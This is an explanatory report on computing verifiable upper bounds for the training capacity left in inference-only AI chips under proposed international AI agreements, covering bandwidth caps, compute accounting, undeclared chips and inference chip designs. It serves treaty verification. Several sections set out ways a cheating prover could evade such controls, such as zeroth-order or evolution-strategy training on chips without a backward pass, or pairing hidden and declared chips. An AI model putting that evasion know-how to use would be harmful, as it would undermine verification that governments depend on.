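# Verifiable bounds on the training capacity left in inference-only AI hardware

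## What the bound is and why it is wanted

Residual training compute is the most training that a stock of AI chips could still contribute, over a stated period, under rules that allow the chips only to run finished models. It matters to people who design international agreements on AI because several proposed agreements would ban or cap the training of new models while leaving existing ones in service. Most chips that run models can also help to train them, so each signatory has reason to ask how much training the other side's permitted chips could do. Residual training compute is measured in FLOP, the unit developers use for training runs; one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. The prover is the party that owns the chips and claims to comply, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The verifier wants an upper bound on residual training compute that does not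 depend on trusting the prover.

### Training, inference and the traffic between racks

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model's layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. Inference consists only of forward passes. After each pass, the chips pick a token and append it to the text, repeating the process until the answer is complete, without changing the weights.

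Training starts with the same forward pass, run on text whose next tokens the developer already has. The chips compare the model's probabilities with those tokens and compute an error. The backward pass then works back through the layers from that error and computes, for each weight, a change that would reduce the error. The full list of these changes, called the gradient, has one entry per weight, so it is about as large as the model. The chips apply the gradient, which changes the weights slightly before the next step.

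A single copy of a large model would take far too long to train, so developers run many copies in parallel, each on its own share of the text. Every copy computes a different gradient, and if each applied only its own, the copies would become different models. In ordinary training they therefore synchronise at every step, which means they exchange gradients, average them and all make the same change. Copies that serve users do not need to synchronise, because one customer's answer does not depend on another's.

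Chips in a data centre are grouped into racks, with very fast links between the chips in each rack. One copy of a large model can occupy dozens of chips or more, and these exchange data constantly during both training and inference, so traffic inside a rack is a poor guide to which of the two it is doing. Each rack also connects to two networks. The backend network carries gradients between racks during training and some large transfers during inference, such as the stored working memory of a long conversation. The frontend network carries prompts in and answers out, and occasionally a full set of weights when a rack loads a model.

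*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the network traffic from training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per entry, the model's gradient takes up about 1.34 terabytes. A rack that sends and receives one gradient in every ten-second training step moves more than 250 billion bytes per second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin round down to 100 billion. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which gives 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 1 million. Training therefore produces about 100,000 times as much traffic. They also tested both on two linked machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the machines averaged about 1 gigabyte per second for training and about 10 kilobytes per second for inference. Four chips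 are thin evidence about a site with tens of thousands, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their estimates imprecise, but a factor of 100,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

This gap suggests capping the traffic between racks at a level high enough for sending answers but too low for exchanging gradients. How much training such a cap prevents depends partly on a physical limit, since a cable with a capacity of one megabyte per second cannot carry two, whatever software runs at either end. It also depends on the training method. People now usually train models by exchanging a full gradient at every step, but that could change, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name better distributed training as the main threat to the whole approach. A limit on training that holds only if nobody uses a better method than those assumed is a conditional bound, and most of the numbers in this field are conditional bounds.

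### Three meanings of "inference-only"

Writers apply the phrase "inference-only hardware" to quite different arrangements. Some mean chips designed for inference. The *Summary* of verification mechanisms by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, mentions Sohu and Groq's chips as examples of a growing market in specialised hardware. Such chips would probably be inefficient at the first, largest stage of training, if they worked for it at all, but a determined state might use them anyway. MIRI therefore asks for a chip deliberately designed to prevent training. A chip that merely happens to be bad at training offers weaker assurance, because nobody had a reason to look for ways around its limits.

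Others mean the same processors that train models today, but with the links out of each rack physically removed or throttled. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set": a small number of chips that are tightly connected to one another but hard to connect to any others. With this restriction, the verifier needs to know only the amount and rate of communication, not what the chips are computing, so the prover does not have to hand over prompts, answers or code.

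The phrase can also describe a record of how the chips were used. The chips remain fully able to train, and the prover uses evidence to show that they did only inference during the period under review. MIRI lists the usual methods: logging chip activity for later audit, rerunning a fraction of that activity on hardware both sides trust, and classifying the work from power draw, bandwidth and other things an outsider can measure. This evidence can be much more detailed than a cap on a cable, but it intrudes more on the prover's secrets.

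These methods give different kinds of bound. Design and physical restriction limit what the chips can do in the future, as long as nobody tampers with them, while evidence covers only the periods already checked. If a check reveals a violation, some training has already taken place, so the bound has to include whatever the prover could finish before the check. Most serious proposals therefore combine restriction with evidence.

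### Who wants such a bound

The most fully drafted agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5e24, so the agreement would have prohibited training either model. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 1e15 FLOP per second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and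 two years to reach the upper one.

A monitored site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1e20 FLOP per second at full speed and would pass 1e24 FLOP in under three hours. Real training runs use chips at less than full speed, but reaching that total would still take only hours. Suppose a restriction imposes a slowdown factor of 1,000, meaning that a training run takes 1,000 times longer than on the same chips without it. The site would still pass 1e24 FLOP in about four months. A statement that training has become "impractical" on the permitted chips is therefore of little use to a signatory, who needs to know the slowdown factor, the number of chips and the period.

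Article VII of the draft, which covers chip use and is reproduced with commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires parties to accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. The methods it allows include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, and reruns of declared work at the treaty agency's own facility. The agency may also restrict how the chips operate, including the bandwidth and delay between them, their rate of computation, their memory speed, and the numerical precision of their arithmetic. Which chips may run at all under such a treaty depends on the quality of the bound, because the owner must power the hardware off if the agency judges that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance. Inspectors must then keep verifying that it stays off.

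The other prominent proposal is "Plan A", set out in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. The group says explicitly that the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how this would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones (the group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent), and move them all into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that each side's auditors may inspect. The blogger expects the monitoring technology to need one or two years of work.

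In *Plan A*, the restriction to inference is temporary. AI Futures Project's follow-up, a list of research the group would like to see, puts the capacity to retrofit data centres for inference-only use first among the verification tasks, but the scenario has the parties resume scaling in January 2030. MIRI envisages a halt of possibly decades. This difference in duration matters more for the bound than any difference in treaty language, because a conditional bound depends on having a complete list of training methods, and a list that is adequate for two years may be badly out of date after twenty. The *Plan A* follow-up also gives a rough idea of how much a bound would help. The group's best guess is that ten times less computing power for research makes the runaway phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8, so the slowdown is less than proportional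 to the cut in compute.

Interest extends beyond these two groups. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the allocation of computing resources between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or soon. Amodo, a firm that builds verification tools, begins its list of example claims with one that a given stock of compute does only inference. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to prioritize, so its engineers had no settled specification to build to at that point.

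The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the share of compute that goes to training, are not enough to guard against covert development or deployment. This seems right for an agreement that also governs what models do once they are running. The objection is weaker for an agreement that only bans large training runs, provided the aggregate figure is a true upper bound and not just a declaration. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, controls on training come too late and inference needs its own controls.

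### The alternative of switching the chips off

If the chips are powered down, residual training compute is zero for as long as inspectors can confirm that no power flows, but the capacity returns when the power does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the chips were destroyed and the factories closed, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, and much less time if the data centres were still standing. They nonetheless chose to let chips run, to keep the benefits of existing models. The AI Futures Project treats an indefinite halt, "Plan S", as a serious rival to its own proposal, Plan A. It repeats Tom Davidson's complaint that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", meaning restricted chips that their owners could quickly redirect if the deal collapsed.

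Switching off the chips, however, would end the services that existing models provide and strand the money invested in data centres. Verification would be cheap by comparison, if its advocates are right. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises Kokotajlo's case, puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and the addition to each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent of its cost. Those figures cover equipment and exclude any loss of inference speed. Switching off also has a strategic disadvantage. If hidden chips make up 1.5 percent of the world's total, they are a small share of the running stock while the other 98.5 percent operate, but they become the largest running stock if every declared chip is switched off.

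### Three kinds of prover

How tight the bound is depends on who owns the chips, because each sort of owner leaves the verifier with different things to believe.

The protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested works well for a cooperative company, one that wants to demonstrate compliance to a regulator or business partner and has no plan to cheat. The company installs the verifier's monitoring program and exports its traffic figures. In the weakest version, the verifier accepts the company's assurance that the figures are complete. For such a company, measurements of ordinary software on ordinary chips give a fair estimate of the remaining training capacity.

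A company that would cheat if it could buys the same chips but controls the operating system, the cabling and the logs. The verifier has to discount the company's own software reports and assume that the company's engineers use the best training methods they can find, published or not. The verifier can still assume that the chips match their manufacturer's design. A company is also constrained by the law and by its own staff, and MIRI observes that domestic firms tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break laws, which makes some of the heavier tools excessive for domestic regulation.

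If the state being checked has its own chip engineers, the verifier can no longer assume that the hardware is unaltered. According to Astral Codex Ten, the few firms able to design or make AI chips are nearly all in the United States, China or places under their strong influence, so the two governments that most need to check each other are also the ones best able to alter a chip. Existing protections would not stop them for long. In MIRI's assessment, the security on current chips was never meant to prevent a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. The verifier therefore can put little trust in reports from inside the machine and must rely on what its own instruments can measure from outside, such as the bits that cross a cable.

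This partly explains why forecasts of feasibility differ so much. The United Nations brief gives "today or in the near future", while Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if governments adopted them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their report plans for security-sensitive uses by militaries and intelligence agencies, rapid progress in algorithms, and large training runs spread over many distant data centres with hardly any loss of efficiency. If training can be spread that efficiently, slow links between sites will do little to limit it, and the hundred-thousandfold gap in traffic will overstate the protection that a bandwidth cap provides.

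## How to calculate the bound

To calculate residual training compute, a verifier starts with the total compute the permitted chips could supply if they all trained at once. It then reduces that figure for each measure it can rely on and adds an allowance for chips it does not know about.

### Raw capacity

The starting figure, C, is the product of four terms:

C = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

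*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the same product to calculate how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The provider takes the chip count and active time from its logs and bills, and assumes a default utilisation where it has no measurement. This is adequate for a cooperative company's bookkeeping, but a verifier calculating an upper bound has to check the two middle terms more carefully, because a prover can increase both.

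A chip's FLOP per second depends on numerical precision. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training through chips, uses the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, about 1e15 operations per second. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, rates the same chip by its speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979e15. Two governments could agree on a number of H100-equivalents and still differ by a factor of two on how much training they had allowed, so an agreement has to specify the precision.

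Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes the gap between peak and achieved speed as large. Forty percent is a plausible figure for a well-run training job, but a better engineering team could beat it. Shavit cautiously assumes that training uses every operation the chips can perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best utilisation a given workload could reach on given hardware as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a verifier who insists on a safe figure will attribute more training capacity to honest owners than anyone could really use.

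### Restrictions, evidence and undeclared chips

If the hardware's training capacity is C without the restriction, a restriction that makes training take S times longer leaves a capacity of C/S, because the hardware completes 1/S as much training in the same period.

The prover can also lower the bound by showing what its chips were doing. If it accounts for all but a fraction f of their capacity C, at most f × C could have gone into training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting: the prover verifies every workload and shows that the workloads' FLOP add up to the data centre's total capacity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the prover argues that too few unverified operations, or chip-hours, remain for a violation.

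Lowering f is hard even for an honest prover. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, this meant a run declared at 1e25 FLOP actually took 1.5e25, so a verifier who credits only the declared figure will find a third of the operations unexplained. Inference has a similar problem, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A chip may do permitted work all day while most of its capacity in FLOP is unaccounted for.

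Because verifiers usually check only a sample, the bound on f also needs a confidence level, such as "below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence." Shavit aims for a 90 percent chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days. He also allows for the fact that records from the start of a run, up to the legal limit, can't prove a violation, because the prover might have stopped there. His guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, unless the verifier halves the threshold it enforces.

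Shavit also assumes that the prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. A government that has decided to leave the agreement can use its whole capacity for training until the next check, whatever f was before.

Undeclared compute, U, counts in full because restrictions don't slow undeclared chips and evidence doesn't cover them. With a restriction alone, residual training compute is C/S + U. With evidence alone, it is f × C + U. With both, it can be as low as f × C/S + U, under conditions described below.

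### A million chips for a year

For example, one million H100-equivalents perform 1e21 FLOP per second at full speed and 4e20 at 40 percent utilisation. A year has about 3.16e7 seconds, so C is about 1.3e28 FLOP. As a check, Shavit's table of past and projected training runs lists a projected ten-trillion-weight version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, at 1.3e28 FLOP. That would take 412,000 H100s a year at full speed, or about a million at 40 percent utilisation.

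A slowdown factor of 1,000 leaves 1.3e25 FLOP a year. Suppose the prover also has 1,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, 0.1 percent of the declared stock. These add another 1.3e25, for a total of 2.5e25 when summed before rounding. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train. So even after a thousandfold slowdown, the owner of a million declared inference chips and 1,000 undeclared ones could do roughly one GPT-4's worth of training a year.

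The total changes a good deal with weaker assumptions:

| Declared chips | Undeclared chips at 0.1% | Undeclared chips at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed 10 times | 1.3e27 FLOP (64 × GPT-4) | 1.9e27 FLOP (95 × GPT-4) |
| Slowed 1,000 times | 2.5e25 FLOP (1.3 × GPT-4) | 6.4e26 FLOP (32 × GPT-4) |
| Switched off | 1.3e25 FLOP (0.6 × GPT-4) | 6.3e26 FLOP (32 × GPT-4) |

A million chips is also a small fraction of the worldwide total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates at about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. For all of these chips, the most favourable combination, a restriction factor of 1,000 with 0.1 percent of chips undeclared, leaves about 4e26 FLOP a year, enough to train GPT-4 about twenty times.

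### Where the thousandfold target comes from

If 5 percent of chips are undeclared, increasing the slowdown on declared chips from 10-fold to 1,000-fold cuts total training capacity to about a third. Switching off every declared chip after that reduces the remaining capacity by only 2 percent. If 0.1 percent of chips are undeclared, the same increase in slowdown cuts the total to about a fiftieth.

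If d is undeclared compute as a share of the declared stock, the total is C × (1/S + d). The two terms are equal when the slowdown S is 1/d, which is 20 if d is 5 percent and 1,000 if d is 0.1 percent. Beyond that point, even an infinite slowdown would at most halve the total, and the verifier would gain more by looking for hidden chips.

The thousandfold target thus depends on an optimistic estimate of how few chips could stay hidden. The AI Futures Project's 80 percent interval for the undeclared share extends down to 0.1 percent, but its estimate that the parties could find 98.5 percent of chips implies a break-even slowdown of only about 65 times. Other sources suggest a larger hidden share. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, uses 5 percent, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers brought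 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about 4 percent of the world's operational stock.

A verifier still has a reason to aim for 1,000, because settling for 20 when only 0.1 percent of chips are hidden leaves 6.4e26 FLOP in the million-chip example, about 25 times more than necessary. Demanding 1,000 when 5 percent are hidden only makes the limit stricter than it needs to be. The stricter limit is the better choice if it barely affects inference. If it affects inference a lot, the verifier needs a better estimate of U before deciding what to demand.

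The essay on verifying inference uses the same reasoning to set a target for evidence, which should account for more than 95 percent of the computing on declared servers. Once less than 5 percent is unexplained, a cheat gains little by secretly using declared chips, because its hidden data centres already provide about as much computing.

The remaining training capacity may still be unsafe. In a year, about 80 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation reach the limit of 1e24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. In the million-chip example, undeclared chips amounting to 0.1 percent of the stock could perform more than twelve times that much computation in the same period. Beyond the thousandfold target, slowing the declared chips further helps little. Whether the parties can accept the remaining capacity is a separate question.

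The sum also assumes that the declared and undeclared chips work separately. They might achieve more together, with the undeclared chips handling the steps that need fast links and the declared chips generating the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts at tasks, can be divided roughly this way. For such methods, C/S + U can be too low, because S describes how the declared chips perform when they do every step themselves.

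### Physical limits and conditional bounds

A verifier can limit three physical quantities: the operations that chips perform, the bits they store and the bits that cross their cables. For example, a rack capped at 100 kilobytes per second can send at most 3.2 terabytes in a year, whatever software it runs.

To convert 3.2 terabytes into a slowdown factor, we need to know how many bytes a training method sends for each step of progress. That figure is based on known algorithms. Sending full gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would use up the year's allowance in a little over two steps. A method that sent a thousandth as much data could complete more than 2,000 steps within the same allowance. Similarly, if a rack holds 20 terabytes of memory and the verifier can account for 99 percent of it, 200 gigabytes remain, and how much training fits in that space depends on the method.

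Counting operations comes closest to bounding training directly. Running at full speed on 8-bit numbers, the million chips can perform at most 6.2e28 FLOP in a year. This limit is five times the central estimate of C, and it holds for any training method that uses the chips' 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. But as training methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model.

Most slowdown factors are therefore conditional bounds, including the one behind the bandwidth limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. The essay on verifying inference says the same of all the measures it recommends, because they work by restricting communication and its writer sees no reason why training must always need more communication than inference.

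Scher and Thiergart sort measures by how well they would survive a change in the way developers build AI. They think inference-only chips, bandwidth limits and classifying workloads by power use or network traffic depend on today's language models and pre-training. Rerunning declared work and letting inspectors read the code would probably remain useful, though the details would have to change. The longest-lasting measures on their list also require the most access to the prover's secrets, so a government that wants its bound to stay valid after current methods change will probably have to let inspectors see more of its code.

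A conditional bound can still be good enough to sign an agreement on, provided the condition is stated with it. An example is "at most 1.3e25 FLOP a year, if no training method needs less than a stated amount of traffic". Leaving out the condition could lead governments to trust the figure too much. With it included, both governments know to recalculate if researchers find a training method that needs less traffic.

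### When the factors multiply

Most proposals combine several measures, and their factors can sometimes, but not always, be multiplied. Suppose a restriction slows training tenfold and evidence accounts for 95 percent of capacity. If the unexplained 5 percent of operations ran on chips that were still under the restriction, the two measures together leave 1/200 of the training capacity, or 6.3e25 FLOP in the million-chip example.

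Slowdown factors from two separate limits cannot always be multiplied. Suppose each round of training takes one hour of computing, followed by an exchange of updates that normally takes almost no time. A bandwidth cap that stretches the exchange to 99 hours slows training by a factor of 100. A limit that cuts the chips' speed to a tenth would, on its own, slow it by a factor of 10. With both limits, each round takes 10 hours of computing and 99 hours of exchange. The combined slowdown is 109, not 1,000, because the bandwidth cap already leaves the chips idle most of the time.

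It is safer to combine the physical quantities first and calculate the slowdown once, at the end. If a cap allows 100 kilobytes per second and replay (rerunning a sample of the recorded work) leaves 1 percent of that traffic unverified, then 1 kilobyte per second remains for undeclared data. The verifier can then calculate how fast the best known training method would run with that bandwidth.

The reduction factors of two measures cannot be multiplied if a single weakness defeats both. If one device both limits a rack's traffic and records it for replay, anyone who gains control of the device defeats both measures. Two factors of 100 then give no reduction instead of a 10,000-fold reduction. A partly shared weakness also makes the combined reduction smaller. Two independent checks that each miss a violation one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred, but if half of each check's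 misses come from a common cause, both will miss it about one time in twenty.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* guards against this by having several trusted machines of different designs repeat the recomputation, and it adds resource accounting and memory wipes. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, including security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance alone once fully built. Extra layers of that kind protect the verifier if one fails, but the best working layer still sets the bound.

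Safeguards on separate hardware are not necessarily independent. A bandwidth cap and a classifier that looks for the traffic pattern of training may come from different manufacturers, but both assume that training involves frequent exchanges of gradients. A new algorithm that exchanges gradients less often could defeat both. Pairing a bandwidth cap with replay is sounder, because replay tests whether the declared program produced the output, which does not depend on what other programs look like from outside.

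If two limits each hold with 95 percent confidence, a bound that relies on both holds with at least 90 percent confidence, so the verifier should report 90 percent.

### Why a speed limit needs a time limit

Slowing training down limits the total amount of training only if the time is also limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes compute, the work done over a period, from computational power, the capacity available at a given moment. Limits on training runs are limits on compute, while caps on bandwidth or chip speed limit computational power.

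A million chips slowed by a factor of 1,000 train at the same rate as 1,000 unrestricted chips, about 4e17 FLOP per second. At that rate they match GPT-4's training compute in about 19 months and reach 1.3e26 FLOP in ten years. The prover can save a half-trained model and resume later, so the period in the formula must start when the verifier could last confirm that no partly trained model existed. That may be the start of the agreement or the most recent verified memory wipe.

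Extending a training run helps a prover much more against a speed limit than against random inspection. Shavit found that using fewer chips over a longer period raises the prover's chance of escaping detection by less than 5 percent, because each chip then faces more inspections before the run ends.

The bound depends on time even when no data passes between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow ones outside. If the chips are H100s, one pod running at 40 percent utilisation performs about 1.6e24 FLOP in a year without sending any data to other pods, which exceeds the limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The prover can always train in a single pod, so isolation can slow a training run by at most a factor equal to the number of pods, however slow the links between pods are. With pods of 128, the maximum slowdown is about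 7,800-fold for a million chips and about 780-fold for 100,000 chips, which is below the thousandfold target. To keep each pod under 1e24 FLOP, the verifier would have to wipe each pod's memory at least every seven months, or every three months if it assumes full utilisation.

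## Chips designed only for inference

The slowdown factor can also come from the chip itself. If a manufacturer made a chip that was bad at training, it would be equally bad in any rack and on any network, so the verifier would not have to watch the cables. How much such a chip could slow training depends on what training uses that inference can do without.

### What inference can do without

Training and inference differ most in how much memory they need. In mixed-precision training, the usual method, chips do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keep a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. Each weight takes up about 16 bytes: 2 for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the precise copy, and 8 for two running averages used by the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A chip that only runs the finished model stores 1 or 2 bytes per weight.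 For a model with 70 billion weights, training takes about 1,120 gigabytes and inference takes 70 or 140. With 80 gigabytes per chip, training needs at least 14 chips and inference needs one or two.

A memory limit would restrict training less than this suggests, because it would limit the size of the model that a rack can train alone but hardly limit the amount of training. A rack with room to serve a large model also has room to train a smaller one. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and the same space holds the full training state of a model with 42 billion weights. The prover can spend as many FLOP on that smaller model as its chips can perform. Real racks have more than 671 gigabytes, since every conversation also needs memory.

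Training also stores activations, the intermediate results of each layer, because the backward pass uses them again. *FZOO* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task) takes 633 gigabytes of memory for a model with 30 billion weights. Sixteen bytes per weight would account for 480 of those gigabytes. A developer who is short of memory can discard the activations and recompute them with a second forward pass. By the usual count, which *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also applies, a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token and a backward pass takes 4. The second forward pass raises the total from 6 to 8, so the chip keeps three-quarters of its training capacity.

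The table adds the other resources that training uses.

| Resource | Could an inference chip lack it? | What inference loses | Training that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for gradients and optimiser state | Only in part | Room for large models and long conversations | All of it, on models 8 to 16 times smaller |
| Stored activations | Yes | Nothing | About three-quarters |
| Arithmetic above 8 bits | Mostly | Some accuracy | Between a quarter and all |
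| Rewritable weights | Yes | The ability to change models | Small add-ons to the fixed model |
| Fast links | Between racks, yes; within a rack, no | Little | Depends on how much the training method sends |
| Software for the backward pass | Yes | Nothing | All of it, once someone writes the software |

Low precision is a weaker barrier to training than it was a few years ago. Many inference chips are fastest on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, while developers long trained in 16-bit. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training V3, the base model of R1, in 8-bit numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic and 8-bit weights (*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, 2025). A chip can also build a 16-bit multiplication out of four 8-bit ones, which is where the quarter in the table comes from.

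Withholding the software for the backward pass stops only users who cannot write it themselves. The backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and Scher and Thiergart see this as the core difficulty in telling training from inference on a chip. To stop users who can write the software, a manufacturer would have to build the order of operations into the hardware.

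### Inference chips on the market

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimate that they would take one to four years to develop. They doubt that existing products would suffice, citing Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, which a blogger named Rand used for training in 2023. This is unsurprising, because the second generation of Inferentia has the same type of processing core and the same 32 gigabytes of memory as the first generation of Trainium, which Amazon sells for training. The two differ mainly in the links between chips.

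Google has also split its product line. In April 2026 it announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. By Google's figures, the inference chip has more memory, 288 gigabytes against 216. Customers want long conversations and large models, which gives chipmakers a commercial reason to add memory to inference chips, although a verifier would prefer them to have little.

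Groq took the opposite course and gave its first chip no external memory, only about 230 megabytes on the chip itself, which makes it very fast at generating text. Holding a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes just over 300 of these chips, and holding its training state would take about 4,900. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and has since announced a successor with about twice the memory per chip, which halves both counts. Training on such chips would be awkward and expensive, but a large inference site would have thousands of them, and a government that wanted to train a model might accept those drawbacks.

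Sohu, a chip that the start-up Etched announced in 2024, runs only transformers, the family of models that includes nearly all large language models. It has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to Etched's specification. Scher and Thiergart think that some specialised chips may already be incapable of useful training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Restricting a chip to transformers doesn't help by itself, since a prover would most likely want to train transformers.

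The most restrictive design fixes the model's weights in the silicon. In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas presented a chip with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, built into its wiring. No software can retrain those weights. The chip has some rewritable memory for conversations and for adapters. Adapters are extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour and usually amount to less than 1 percent of its size. An owner could train adapters and use the chip's output as training data for a model elsewhere, but could not train a new large model on the chip.

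Needing a new chip for every new model would be a serious drawback for most customers, but much less of one under an agreement that freezes models as they are. The larger obstacle is that almost all existing chips can train models, and a new design doesn't remove that capacity until owners replace the old chips.

### Training with forward passes alone

Suppose a manufacturer did remove everything that the backward pass depends on. The prover could still train with zeroth-order methods, which need only forward passes. The chips add a small random change to every weight and measure the model's error on a batch of text. They then subtract the same change from the original weights and measure the error again. The two errors give an estimate of the gradient:

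estimated gradient = z × [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

Here w is the list of weights, z the random change, ε a small number that scales it, and L the error. The fraction is a single number that measures how steeply the error rises in the direction z. The chips move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeat with a new z.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MeZO that made this practical for large models. Storing z would double the memory, so MeZO stores only the seed of a random number generator and regenerates z from it when needed. Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights on a single 80-gigabyte chip, where ordinary fine-tuning could handle only 2.7 billion. On a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO matched ordinary fine-tuning to within 1 percent,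 or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps instead of 625, but each step was much faster, and with the 30-billion-weight model MeZO needed only half the chip-hours.

Later work has reduced the number of training steps and forward passes. *FZOO* reports better accuracy than MeZO with a third as many forward passes on average. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) tuned the same 13-billion-weight model for one task in 70 steps by trying many random changes in each step.

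Evolution strategies, a closely related family of methods, test many slightly altered versions of a model at once, score each one, and shift the weights towards the alterations that scored well. EGGROLL, a method by Sarkar and colleagues, does this efficiently by giving each alteration a simple structure that the chip can apply on top of one shared copy of the weights. It runs at up to 91 percent of the speed of plain inference. In 12 hours on 32 chips, it raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 percent. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) replaced EGGROLL's two evaluations per alteration with one and got significantly better results in the same running time in eleven of fourteen tests, on models of up to 14 billion weights.

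Studies differ on how much extra computing this kind of post-training needs without a backward pass. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses backward passes. GRPO processed about 40,000 answers at 8 FLOP per weight and token. The evolution strategy ran 30 altered models on 200 prompts for 100 rounds, or 600,000 forward passes at 2 FLOP per weight and token, which is 3.7 times as much computing. With 300 rounds, it used 11 times as much. Sarkar and colleagues compared results after equal time on the same hardware and found no penalty. On a number puzzle, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35 percent accuracy, and GRPO brought it to 23 percent. They chose a type of model that uses little memory per conversation, which favours their method.

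In the example of a million chips running for a year, slowdown factors of 3.7 and 11 leave 3.4e27 and 1.1e27 FLOP for post-training of this kind. Even the lower figure is more than fifty times GPT-4's training compute. A cautious verifier would assume no slowdown, so the lack of a backward pass on a chip gives no useful bound on post-training.

### Why pre-training is harder

Pre-training, or training a model from scratch, is much harder to do with forward passes alone. Testing one random change to the weights gives very little information about a gradient with billions of entries. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) show in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared size of the true gradient, is about d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of random changes tried. To keep the error no larger than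 the gradient, n has to be about as large as d. Each trial also takes more compute on a larger model, so the compute per step grows with the square of the model's size.

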